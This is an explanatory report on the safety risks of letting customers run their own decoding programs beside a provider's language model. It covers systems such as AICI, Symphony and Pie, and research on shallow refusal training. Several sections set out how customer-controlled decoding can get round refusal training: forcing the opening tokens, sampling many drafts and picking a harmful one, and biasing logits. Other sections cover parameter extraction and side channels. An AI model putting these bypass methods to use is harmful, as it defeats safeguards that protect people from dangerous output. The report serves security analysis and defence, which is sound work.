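# Safety implications of letting customers run custom decoding programs on an AI provider's servers

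## How a model's reply is generated and where the safeguards sit

A custom decoding program is code, written by a customer of an AI provider, that chooses a language model's output one token at a time. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. The model computes a score for every possible next token, and separate software, called the decoder, uses the scores to choose one. On most commercial services, the provider writes the decoder and customers can adjust a few settings. *Serve Programs, Not Prompts* (Gim and Zhong, 2025) proposes that customers send their own decoding code, which the provider would run on its own machines, next to the model.

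The customer's code has to run on the provider's servers because the model's scores for possible next tokens take up a lot of data. GPT-4's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so Gim and Zhong estimate that one full set of next-token probabilities takes about 200 kilobytes. For a 500-token reply, sending every set to the customer's computer would mean transferring about 100 megabytes and making a network round trip for each token.

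Letting customers run their own decoding programs raises a safety question because providers built their safeguards around a decoder they control. These include training that makes a model likely to decline harmful requests, filters on prompts and replies, monitoring of accounts, and measures that keep the model's parameters secret. Gim and Zhong describe the change as a shift in the trust boundary, since a decoding program is code rather than data like a prompt. The change matters more for some safeguards than others because they act at different points in the process that produces a reply.

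### The generation loop

Generation starts with a tokenizer, a program that cuts the input text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. According to OpenAI's help page on token settings, a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word is split. The input text includes any standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, the customer's latest message, and any part of the reply generated so far.

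The model then makes a forward pass, which is one run over the text so far. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the network as compressing the text into a single list of roughly one thousand to ten thousand numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives that token's raw score, called its logit. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding the same amount to all of them has no effect.

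A token's internal representation depends only on the tokens before it, so the server can store these intermediate results, called the KV cache, and process only the newest token at each step. This avoids repeating most of the computation. *Pie* (Gim, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the server first processes the prompt in parallel to fill the cache, then generates the reply token by token, while a scheduler advances many requests in lockstep as one batch. On a shared service, those requests can come from different tenants, meaning customers on the same hardware.

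Next the decoder turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp\big((z_i + b_i)/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((z_j + b_j)/T\big)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The logit bias $b_i$ is a number the customer adds to the score of a chosen token; it is zero for every other token. On models that support the setting, OpenAI accepts biases from −100 to 100.

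OpenAI's help page includes the unfinished sentence "To reheat the soup, use a". Suppose, for simplicity, that the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 2 for "pan", 1 for "pot" and 0 for "microwave". At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If a customer gives "microwave" a bias of +3, its exponential rises from 1 to 20.09, the total rises to 30.19, and the probabilities become 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The bias raises the chance of "microwave" from about one in eleven to two in three without changing the model or the logits it computes.

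At temperature 1, a bias of $b$ multiplies a token's odds by $e^b$, which is about 20 for a bias of 3, whatever the other logits are. A bias of −100 makes the token extremely unlikely. Temperature affects all the candidates at once and, unlike a bias, can't change their order. Setting it to 0.5 would raise the probability of "pan" from 0.665 to 0.867, and setting it to 2 would lower it to 0.506, but "pan" would remain the most likely token in both cases.

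The last step is sampling, which draws one token at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. A dart that lands at 0.7 hits "pot" on the original line, where "pot" runs from 0.665 to 0.910, but hits "microwave" on the biased line. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token instead of drawing at random. Many decoders also drop improbable tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Decoders drop these tokens because small risks accumulate over a reply. If 3% of the probability at each step lies on implausible tokens, a 500-token reply drawn without any such cut will almost certainly contain at least one.

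The server appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the loop until the model produces a special end token, the reply reaches a length limit, or a stop sequence specified by the customer appears. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists these cases and several others, including a refusal.

A forward pass processes the text so far in the same way, whoever wrote it. Assistant prefill relies on this by letting the customer write the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. In the example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the customer asks for the Latin word for ant, offers three lettered options and begins the reply with "The answer is (". The model supplies the letter C. Anthropic accepts prefills only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for any other model. A decoding program that picks the tokens itself can also insert text for the model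 to continue from, but it can do so at any point in the reply and after seeing the model's probabilities.

### Five grades of customer control

Customers can have anything from a slight influence on this loop to full command of it.

| Grade of control | What the customer supplies | What chooses the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric settings | Temperature, top-p, logit bias | The provider's decoder |
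| Schema or grammar | A description of the permitted output | The provider's decoder, from the tokens that fit |
| Code installed at start-up | Arguments for code that the operator has loaded | The provider's decoder, after the installed code has changed the logits |
| Code sent with a request | A function that the server calls at every step | The provider's decoder, after the customer's function has changed the logits |
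| Whole-loop program | A program that calls for forward passes | The customer's program |

Numeric settings are the familiar way for customers to control decoding. Many decoding methods need the model's next-token probabilities, and *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of such methods, notes that the provider often implements them while the customer only sets a parameter. Aboulalaâ reports that several frontier models now reject even sampling settings unless they are the defaults.

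Constrained decoding enforces a schema or grammar by restricting each next token to those that keep the output valid (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026). A decoder can do this by setting the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity before softmax. If a rule excluded "pan" in the soup example, the probability of "pot" would rise to 0.731 and that of "microwave" to 0.269. The customer writes the rules, but the provider's software enforces them.

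Customers can use custom logic that is already installed on the server without writing any code themselves. *Logits Processors*, a design document for the widely used open-source server vLLM, defines a logits processor as a function that changes the logits between the forward pass and softmax. The built-in processors load when the server starts. One possible use is to end a reply after a set number of steps by masking every token except the end token. A request can include arguments for a processor, which can reject invalid ones. The processor operates on the whole batch, so it receives scores for every request in progress, not just those of the customer who switched it on. This access is tolerable when the operator has chosen the code and had time to read it.

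Code sent with a request can do the same job at the same place in the loop. But it comes from outside and may be new each time, and the operator has no natural moment to review it. The server still runs the loop, counts the tokens and delivers the text.

A whole-loop program takes over those tasks as well. Symphony, which Gim and Zhong propose, offers a call that runs one forward pass and returns the probabilities for the next token. The customer's program tokenizes the text, makes the call, draws a token, and repeats the process unless it has drawn the end token. The core of their example takes only a few lines. Pie, a later system from the same Yale group, also works this way. Such a program can keep several drafts going at once, throw some away, or contact an outside service halfway through a sentence. The provider's software can reliably detect only a series of forward passes, and the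 program decides which of the resulting tokens make up the reply.

### Where each safeguard sits

Refusal training makes a model likely to decline harmful requests by adjusting its weights, the numbers that are fixed once training ends. No separate component triggers or reports a refusal. During generation, the weights produce high logits, or scores, for tokens that lead into a refusal, and the refusal comes out as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three events: a refusal written by the model is a standard text response, a stop by a classifier is a successful response with "refusal" as the reason it ended, and a request that fails validation returns an error code.

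Safety instructions are text in the context, tokenized like everything else, which the model processes before the customer's question. Anthropic's interface has a system field for instructions meant to apply from the first turn, and developers can add more partway through a conversation with its newer models. Like refusal training, instructions affect the reply only by changing the logits.

Watermarks are statistical patterns that let someone recognise machine-written text later. The sampler adds them, so watermarking shares its position with a decoding program more exactly than any other safeguard does. Gim, Ma and colleagues mention watermarking and some kinds of safety filter as techniques that need extra logic around the sampling step.

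Classifiers are separate models, or small add-ons to the main one, that check for harmful content and can stop the exchange. An input classifier reads the prompt before the model replies. An output classifier reads the reply, and providers that stream text to the customer run it while the reply is being generated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design used at Anthropic that does both. Its exchange classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then evaluates the reply alongside the prompt as the server samples each batch of tokens. It can therefore stop the exchange before any output or in the middle of a sentence. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells customers to discard any text received before the stop.

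The third place for a safeguard is inside the forward pass. As a model processes text, it computes internal activations, which are long lists of numbers at every layer. A small classifier called a probe can take these activations as input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used activations from a middle layer of Google's model to train probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has since put such probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes add little computation because the forward pass has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues also apply probes to replies, scoring each token and averaging the scores over a sliding window. In their production system, a probe screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier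 model.

Once a customer's code chooses the tokens, each safeguard's position relative to the sampler matters. An input classifier finishes before the first token is chosen. An output classifier receives only the text that results from the choices. A probe reads the model's activations before each choice, and the chosen token then affects the next set of activations because the model processes it as part of the text at the next step.

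Logging and account enforcement operate outside the token-generation loop. The provider records what customers send and receive, looks for patterns over hours or months, and can warn or suspend an account. OpenAI's developer reference includes an optional field where a business can identify its end users, which OpenAI says can help it monitor and detect abuse. These safeguards depend on an accurate record of what customers sent and received.

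### Three kinds of customer

The ordinary customer has a legitimate task and competent code. In Gim and Zhong's example, the developer of a code editor with live completion wants suggestions to follow house conventions and finds that temperature and a basic JSON mode (output in a standard data format) are not enough. Such customers run into safeguards too. According to Anthropic's documentation, benign cybersecurity work and beneficial life-sciences research can both trigger its classifiers. A provider has to keep the service usable for these customers, who may want more control for good reasons and have no interest in removing a safeguard.

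Careless customers also mean no harm but cause effects they did not intend. OpenAI warns that biasing part of a word can affect other words that contain the same token, and that a model may repeat a word too often if the word's positive bias is too large. Mistakes in code can be bigger. A whole-loop program that fails to check for the end token will keep requesting forward passes until it hits a limit, and if the provider has not set one, other tenants lose computing time.

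A hostile customer writes the program to harm the provider, other tenants or people outside. Gim and Zhong name four dangers: the program could exhaust the server's resources, compromise the model's confidentiality, evade its safety training, or recover its parameters by analysing the probabilities. To protect the system and the other tenants, they call for sandboxing (an environment that limits what untrusted code can read, change or contact), resource accounting and fine-grained access control. These measures are much better suited to stopping a program that overuses the processor or tries to read files it should not than one that stays inside its sandbox and uses only the probabilities the server gives it. Those probabilities may be enough to evade safety training or estimate parameters.

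## Systems that already run customers' decoding logic

Customers often can't get the same results from prompts and settings, or the workaround is slow and expensive, so providers have a reason to take these risks. Researchers have built systems that run the customer's decoding logic next to the model, and widely used serving software now offers a more restricted version.

### What customers gain

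Many customers pass a model's reply straight to another program, which may fail if the reply opens with a friendly remark. Customers can ask the model in the prompt to leave the remark out, but code that controls the choice of tokens can make such a remark impossible.

Other customers want to search among possible replies. Taking the most probable token at each step rarely produces the most probable reply overall, because an unlikely word may lead to a very likely continuation. To address this, beam search keeps the best few partial replies at each step. Tree-of-Thought similarly explores several lines of reasoning and drops those that look unpromising. Customers who use built-in versions of these methods depend on the people who maintain them. According to Gim and colleagues, vLLM's developers considered removing beam search because of its complexity.

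Control over the KV cache can save a lot of computation. The code editor in Gim and Zhong's example sends almost the same text after every keystroke, and the server saves work only if it still holds the cached results for that text. Servers usually follow a general rule for what to keep, such as discarding whatever has gone unused the longest. The editor's developer knows which text will be sent again but can't act on that knowledge. Some providers let customers mark text for caching in advance. Gim and Zhong say this still doesn't suit programs that branch or call themselves repeatedly.

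Network round trips also add overhead. When a model needs to look something up during a task, the server normally stops generating and sends a description of the lookup to the customer's computer, which does the lookup and sends a new request with the result added. If the server has discarded its cached work by then, it has to process the whole history again. A program running beside the model could do the lookup itself and continue generating from the same point.

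Some customers would also use the access to add their own checks. Gim and colleagues wrote a watermarking program for Pie in 43 lines and an output validator in 52. Microsoft's *AI Controller Interface* suggests removing sensitive details from background material before the model starts its analysis, or letting a piece of text influence one part of a chain of reasoning but not another. Such checks can make a customer's product safer, but they can't replace the provider's safeguards because customers can remove the checks they add.

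### LMQL and AICI

*Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022), a paper from ETH Zurich, suggests that vendors run customers' decoding code. It describes LMQL, a query language that combines ordinary text, Python code and named gaps for the model to fill. The customer can attach conditions to each gap, such as a maximum number of words or a list of permitted answers. LMQL turns those conditions into a mask that excludes unsuitable tokens at each step.

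The LMQL experiments show how access to the decoding loop can save customers money. They compared LMQL with a Python program that could only request text in chunks, inspect each chunk and then send everything back for more. On a question-answering task with Wikipedia lookups, the Python program started decoding five times and used 3,404 billable tokens, while LMQL started once and used 807. On an arithmetic problem where an external calculator did the sums, LMQL reduced billable tokens from 3,649 to 550. These were small demonstrations on open models that are now very old, but the saving comes from not resending and reprocessing the same text, which doesn't depend on the model.

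In LMQL's original design, the customer's computer runs the decoding loop and a server supplies only the forward passes. OpenAI's interface didn't give Beurer-Kellner and colleagues enough access to do this efficiently, so they tested GPT-3 only in a limited way. In an appendix, they suggest that vendors could support LMQL either by offering the necessary forward passes as a service or by accepting LMQL code and running it. They advise vendors that run the code to sandbox it, as in serverless computing (cloud services that run customers' code on demand), because a query can contain arbitrary code. They don't discuss how such code might affect a model's safety training.

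Microsoft Research built a working version of the second option, the *Artificial Intelligence Controller Interface (AICI)*, published in 2024. AICI runs programs called controllers on the same machine as the model. Controllers are modules in WebAssembly (Wasm), a portable code format, and they run in a sandbox where they can use only the functions the host grants. They run on the ordinary processor (CPU) while the graphics processor (GPU) computes the next set of logits.

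The server calls the controller three times per token. Before generation, the controller can stop or pause the reply, or split it into parallel branches. During the forward pass, it computes which tokens to allow and returns them as logit biases. It can also go back to an earlier point or insert a fixed sequence of tokens. After the server samples a token, the controller updates its records. Microsoft calls this a "prompt-as-program" interface.

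The tutorial shows how much of a reply can come from the customer's code. Its example task is to produce a numbered list of the five most popular types of vehicle. A short Python script, sent with the request, writes "1." into the text, lets the model continue to the end of the line, and then does the same for "2." through "5." The model supplies cars, motorcycles, bicycles, trucks and boats. In the published run, the server sampled 16 tokens and fast-forwarded through 37 more that the script had fixed.

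An AICI controller chooses the permitted tokens while the forward pass is still running, so its choice can't depend on the scores from that pass. The functions Microsoft Research lists for the interface include constraining, backtracking and branching, but none returns the model's probabilities. Controllers also can't access files or the network. AICI therefore gives customers considerable control over the text while revealing less about the model than the Yale systems do.

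Speed was not much of an obstacle. Microsoft Research estimates that one generation step takes 20 to 50 milliseconds, and computing the permitted tokens for the grammar of the C programming language took about 2 milliseconds. A further delay that couldn't be overlapped with generation added about 0.3 milliseconds per step with 10 sequences in progress and 0.7 milliseconds with 40.

AICI remained a prototype, and its documentation mentions servers shared by several tenants only as something it would "eventually" support. In the repository, Microsoft now directs people who need only constrained decoding to LLGuidance, a narrower library described there as an actively maintained evolution of AICI. With LLGuidance, the customer can describe the permitted output and the operator's software enforces it, which meets this common need without requiring anyone to run a customer's program.

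### Symphony and Pie

Gim and Zhong's Symphony instead treats the serving software as an operating system and customers' programs as processes. Its single call for model computation, pred, takes a file of cached results and a list of tokens with their positions in the text. It adds the new tokens to the cache and returns a set of next-token probabilities for each one.

Returning one set of probabilities for each token lets a program check several guesses in a single forward pass, a technique called speculative decoding. The tokens on the list can come from anywhere, including text the customer wrote. Programs can copy cache files, cut pieces out of them and leave them for later programs. Symphony would control access to these files with ordinary file permissions. For example, everyone could read a file of standing instructions, but only an administrator could change it.

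The evidence for Symphony's speed comes from a simulation. The test application received a topic, fetched one of 100 documents of 3,000 tokens each and wrote an answer. A custom program kept the cached results for the 20 most popular topics. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 GPU, estimated throughput was up to seven times that of vLLM when most requests concerned a few topics. However, the simulated programs were all identical and started and finished together. A real service would have to schedule many different programs at once, and Gim and Zhong acknowledge that their figures leave out this overhead.

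Pie, the later Yale system, has been implemented and has three layers. The application layer runs each customer program in its own Wasm sandbox. The control layer allocates memory, handles calls that don't need the GPU, and batches those that do. The inference layer runs the batches on the GPU. Every forward pass goes through the control layer, which belongs to the operator, so that layer is a natural place to count or refuse requests.

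Customers' programs can use 42 functions, 18 of which run the model and manage its memory. The other 24 cover general services such as exchanging messages with the customer, communicating with other programs and contacting outside websites. Contacting outside websites is a large step beyond AICI, whose controllers have no network access. One function returns the model's next-token probabilities, by default for the 256 most likely tokens.

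Gim and colleagues illustrate the system with a program that adds ten tokens to the text "Hello,". The program first has the server tokenize the text. It then reserves memory for the tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model) and for a KV cache long enough to hold the prompt and ten more tokens. A forward pass over the prompt fills the first part of the cache and produces an output from which the server can derive next-token probabilities. The program then gets the probabilities, picks the most likely token, prints it, and runs a forward pass on it to extend the cache, repeating these steps ten times. Finally, it releases the memory.

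This takes 27 lines written out in full, or three with Pie's support library. One line selects the token, and the customer could replace it with any other rule. Another line prints the token, and the customer could delete it or print something else. The example doesn't check for the end token, so the text stops after ten tokens only because the customer set that limit.

To measure how much latency this design adds, the researchers ran Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on one NVIDIA L4 GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. They report 3 to 12% added latency for text completion, a standard task. The delay per token, compared with vLLM, was as follows:

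| Model size | vLLM | Pie | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 16.83 ms | 18.75 ms | 11.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | 30.30 ms | 32.01 ms | 5.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 64.06 ms | 65.59 ms | 2.4% |

The extra time hardly changes with the size of the model, so it matters less as the forward pass gets longer. For the largest model, 1.32 of the 1.53 extra milliseconds came from moving the choice of token out of the provider's pipeline, because Pie then can't overlap sampling with the work on the GPU as vLLM does. Running the program in the Wasm sandbox added about a thousandth of a millisecond. Starting a program took between 10 and 81 milliseconds, even when almost 900 programs started together.

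The benefits appeared in agent workflows, where a model alternates between writing and using outside tools. Gim and colleagues report 1.3 to 3.4 times the throughput of existing systems. An agent that made eight calls to outside services gained up to 30% in throughput, while agents that made fewer than two gained nothing. With the smaller models, most of the improvement came from avoiding network round trips. With models of 8 billion parameters or more, it came mainly from keeping the KV cache while the agent waited for a reply.

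The biggest gains required knowledge that only the customer has. In one test, the researchers assumed an agent that used some tools much more than others, didn't need a response from most of its calls and used most tools only once. Its program kept the descriptions of popular tools in the cache, made each call as soon as the model had finished writing it, and dropped descriptions it no longer needed. With all three changes, throughput was 3.5 times that of the same workflow on vLLM. A provider's general-purpose decoder couldn't safely make those assumptions for every customer.

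These results are good evidence that customers' programs can be fast, but they come from one small GPU and models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The comparison also used vLLM 0.6.0, which was not the newest version at the time. Pie has a single central scheduler, and Gim and colleagues say that a deployment across many machines would need a distributed one. In their October 2025 release notice, at the top of the package page, they recommend the software for testing and research only.

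### What production software accepts

Gim and Zhong believe that giving customers full control requires entirely new serving software. Developers of production systems have been more cautious and allow custom code only as logits processors. These systems differ mainly in who can add a processor and when.

vLLM leaves the decision to whoever starts the server. According to vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, in the version current in November 2026, the set of processors is fixed once the server has finished loading, and a request can't bring a new one. The operator can name a processor in the launch command. vLLM also searches the installed Python packages for processors and loads every one that a package advertises, so an operator has to know what those packages contain.

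When customers send arguments to an installed processor, their control over the output depends on what the processor does with those arguments. In vLLM's example, the customer sends a token ID and the processor masks every other token in the vocabulary. The example is deliberately artificial, but it shows that a customer can dictate the output without supplying code if the operator has installed a processor that allows it.

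NVIDIA's NIM, a packaged model server, exposes this feature to its users. According to NVIDIA's *Custom Logits Processing*, the operator puts the code in a folder that the server can read and names it at launch, and clients can then turn it on for individual requests. The operators here are NVIDIA's customers, and the code they add runs on a server they control. This is much easier to trust than a provider running code from thousands of outside accounts.

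Dynamo, another NVIDIA product, works with several serving engines, but as of June 2026 its support for custom decoding logic was less developed. The vLLM edition of NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* describes a common interface for custom processors but supplies only a test that forces the model to answer "Hello world!". NVIDIA has postponed a general loader. The edition for the SGLang engine has the same restriction. It also warns that the test keeps a record of every request in memory until the server process ends, which would be unacceptable in normal use.

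SGLang, an open-source alternative to vLLM, accepts code inside a request. According to SGLang's *Sampling Parameters*, the customer writes a processor in Python, converts it into a string and sends it with the prompt. The server turns the string back into an object and applies it to the logits at each step. This works only if the operator started the server with a particular option. In May 2026, MITRE's *CVE-2026-7304* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, recorded a serious vulnerability connected with that option. SGLang still documented the request field that month.

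Anyone who runs the software can use the feature. The documentation doesn't list which commercial hosts, if any, enable it for outside customers. A company that uses it on a private server for its own staff faces a much smaller risk than a public service.

### Risks named in the two Yale papers

The Yale researchers acknowledge that their designs create security problems. Gim and Zhong write that running customers' programs "fundamentally shifts the trust boundary within the serving system". The risks include resource exhaustion, lost confidentiality, parameter extraction and jailbreaking (getting a model to act against its safety training). The Pie paper adds side channels, which reveal information indirectly, for instance through how long an operation takes, and notes that network access gives an attacker more options.

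Letting programs manage their own caches is part of what makes these systems useful, but it also means one program can hold memory that others need. When memory runs out, Pie ends the most recently started programs until it has freed enough. A program that takes too much memory can therefore keep running while later programs that use less are ended.

Neither paper tests any of these attacks. Gim and colleagues consider a full treatment of security beyond the scope of their work, though they call hardening "essential for commercial adoption". They suggest quotas and rate limits for each program, network access restricted to what the operator explicitly allows, and limits on the logits that programs receive. Quotas and network restrictions are common in other cloud services. Limits on logits would make it harder to extract parameters or use the model's probabilities to steer the output, but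 the program would still choose the tokens. AICI's scripts, for example, can already write fixed text into a reply without receiving any probabilities.

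## Refusal training when the customer chooses the tokens

Refusal training protects a model only if the decoder samples faithfully from the model's probabilities. The training makes a refusal likely, so a provider's own decoder will usually return one, but other continuations remain possible. A customer's decoding program can reach them by sampling again, picking an improbable token or writing part of the reply itself, and the model's weights cannot prevent this.

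### Refusal as a probability

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traces several known ways around refusals to what it calls shallow safety alignment, in which safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply.

If $x$ is a harmful request and $h$ is a harmful reply of $n$ tokens, the probability of the reply is

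$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_2, \ldots, h_n \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, the first factor falls to zero while the second stays at one, so ordinary sampling would never produce the harmful reply. But if a customer's program writes the first token itself, the probability of the harmful reply is just the second factor, which training has left unchanged.

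A program can also generate several drafts and select one, which raises the chance that a harmful draft is available to select. If the drafts are independent and each has probability $p$ of containing harmful content, the chance that at least one of $K$ drafts does is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a 1% chance per draft, which grows to about 60% over 90 drafts. Over 500 drafts it would exceed 99%. Customers of an ordinary service can resend a request too, but each attempt is a separate request with its own reply. In the example program that Gim and Zhong print, several parallel threads start from copies of one cached prompt, so a program could make many drafts without reprocessing it each time.

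Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing decoding settings can weaken refusals, and Qi and colleagues reproduced the result. A logit bias could in principle do the same, because it changes the odds of individual tokens.

### Where training changes the model

To find out where safety training takes effect, Qi and colleagues compared aligned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters, with their base models, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training. They used 330 harmful instructions and a harmful answer to each. At every position in an answer, they gave both versions the same request and the same text so far, then measured how much the next-token probabilities differed. Their measure was KL divergence:

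$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the aligned model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the base model's. If the two models assign the same probabilities, $D$ is zero. If only two tokens are possible, and the aligned model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.99 while the base model gives it 0.10, $D$ is about 2.2.

For both pairs of models, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Well into a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 later on.

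Qi and colleagues also started the base models' replies with a short refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", and let the models continue. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. So a model can become much safer just by learning to start a refusal, because it has already learned from ordinary text how such sentences continue.

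Common training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example replies don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on replies the model itself generates, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

The mathematics of training has a similar effect. The usual loss for a target token with probability $p$ is $-\ln p$, and a training step pushes up that token's logit in proportion to $1-p$. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.10, it gets a push of 0.90, while a later token that is already at 0.98 because the refusal is under way gets a push of only 0.02. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove a version of this for two standard training methods. Their proof assumes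 that the model becomes almost certain of each later token. Real models are less certain than that, and Lyu and colleagues count probabilities around 0.5 as high for open-ended text. The theorem is therefore better at explaining why training favours early tokens than at predicting how large the effect is.

### Making refusals last longer

Qi and colleagues' first remedy was to train Llama-2-7B-Chat to switch to a refusal after starting a harmful reply. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse straight away, and otherwise to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions so that the model would keep its other abilities.

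| Test | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer already in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens of a harmful answer already in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changed decoding settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. The improvements are large for a small amount of extra training, but the program in the last case would still get a harmful reply to about one request in nine.

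The second remedy protects refusals when customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data. It discourages large changes to the probabilities of a reply's first five tokens. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama gave harmful replies to 88.9% of test requests with standard training and 4.6% with the constraint. The constraint wouldn't help against a decoding program, which doesn't change the weights and can choose those five tokens directly.

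Recovery training also becomes less effective as the harmful text already in the response gets longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with this training. When the response already contained 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 such tokens. The test on Claude needed only assistant prefill, which Anthropic has since withdrawn from its newer models.

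Bach and colleagues tried to improve on recovery training by looking for where safety training was incomplete. They compared the logits of the base and aligned models in harmful contexts, found the 100 tokens that the base model favoured most strongly relative to the aligned one, and trained the aligned model to lower their scores. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful openings succeeded 23.0% of the time before either remedy, 0.8% after recovery training and 0.5% after the new method. The new method reduced the success rate by a smaller proportion on newer models, from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

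Changing the order of training examples can help too. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained models first on requests where the model's own reply already resembled the safe answer, then gradually on harder ones. Across three model families, this lowered the success rate of five kinds of attack by an average of 16.5 percentage points compared with training in random order. It also extended the effect of safety training beyond the first few tokens.

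Lyu and colleagues found that recovery training is less effective when harmful text appears later in a reply, and that training models to recover from any point reduces this weakness.

All this training makes a model less likely to continue with harmful text after a bad start, so it should be worth having even when customers choose the tokens. But trained models still fail some of the time, and a program could exploit that by trying repeatedly. Most of the evidence also comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

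Some remedies act during generation instead, where it matters who runs the code. At every step, Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred, which cut the success rate of short harmful openings from 47.5% to 0.2% on Llama 3.1 8B. This requires keeping both models in memory and doing extra computation for each token. Zhang and colleagues pause generation at intervals, insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and check whether the model now refuses. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. A version that applies a probe to the model's activations at the marker reached nearly 100% on open models, up to 2,500 tokens into the response.

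A customer who replaces the ordinary decoder also removes these methods if they are built into it. A provider could instead adjust the logits before the customer's program receives them, or run the checks inside its own forward-pass service. The program could still choose tokens, but after each choice the provider would adjust the next logits or run another check.

### What published refusal rates measure

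Developers publish refusal results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. These results apply to the model as the developer deploys it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives scores by category of harm and estimates how often disallowed content would appear in realistic traffic. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used conversations modelled on difficult examples from production, because its older tests had become too easy to show much progress. OpenAI said in an August 2026 update that it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because those settings account for most use. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests.

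These figures help predict what ordinary customers will receive, but not what a program will find if it generates many replies and selects one. Imagine two models that each refuse 99% of harmful requests when tested once per request. The first always fails on the same 1% of requests and never on the others. The second has a 1% chance of failing each time it replies, whatever the request. After 90 drafts per request, the first has still failed on only 1% of requests, but the second has failed at least once on about 60%.

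Small open models behave somewhat like the second case. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B 50 undisguised harmful requests. In the basic test, none of the replies counted as harmful. When the researchers generated 100 replies to each request with the same wording and settings, an evaluator model flagged at least one reply as harmful for half of the requests. A cruder test, which only looked for refusal phrases, gave a figure of 100%. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated, and choosing among 100 replies gives an evaluator more chances to make a mistake, so even the 50% figure is uncertain. The model also dates from 2023. But the experiment shows that a model can score zero in a single round and still produce harmful replies when sampled repeatedly.

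*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four somewhat newer open models on 876 harmful prompts, using four temperatures and five random seeds. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) changed at least once across these runs. Copyright requests were by far the least stable, while self-harm requests were very stable, so much of the variation probably reflects unclear rules about what to refuse. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the overall verdict 92.5% of the time. One reply is therefore a fairly good guide to that model's usual behaviour, but a program that selects its output needs the model to comply only once.

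Two other 2026 papers reached similar conclusions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* found persistent failures with the prompt and settings held fixed. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* concluded that three or fewer samples per prompt can't show that a model is free of failures.

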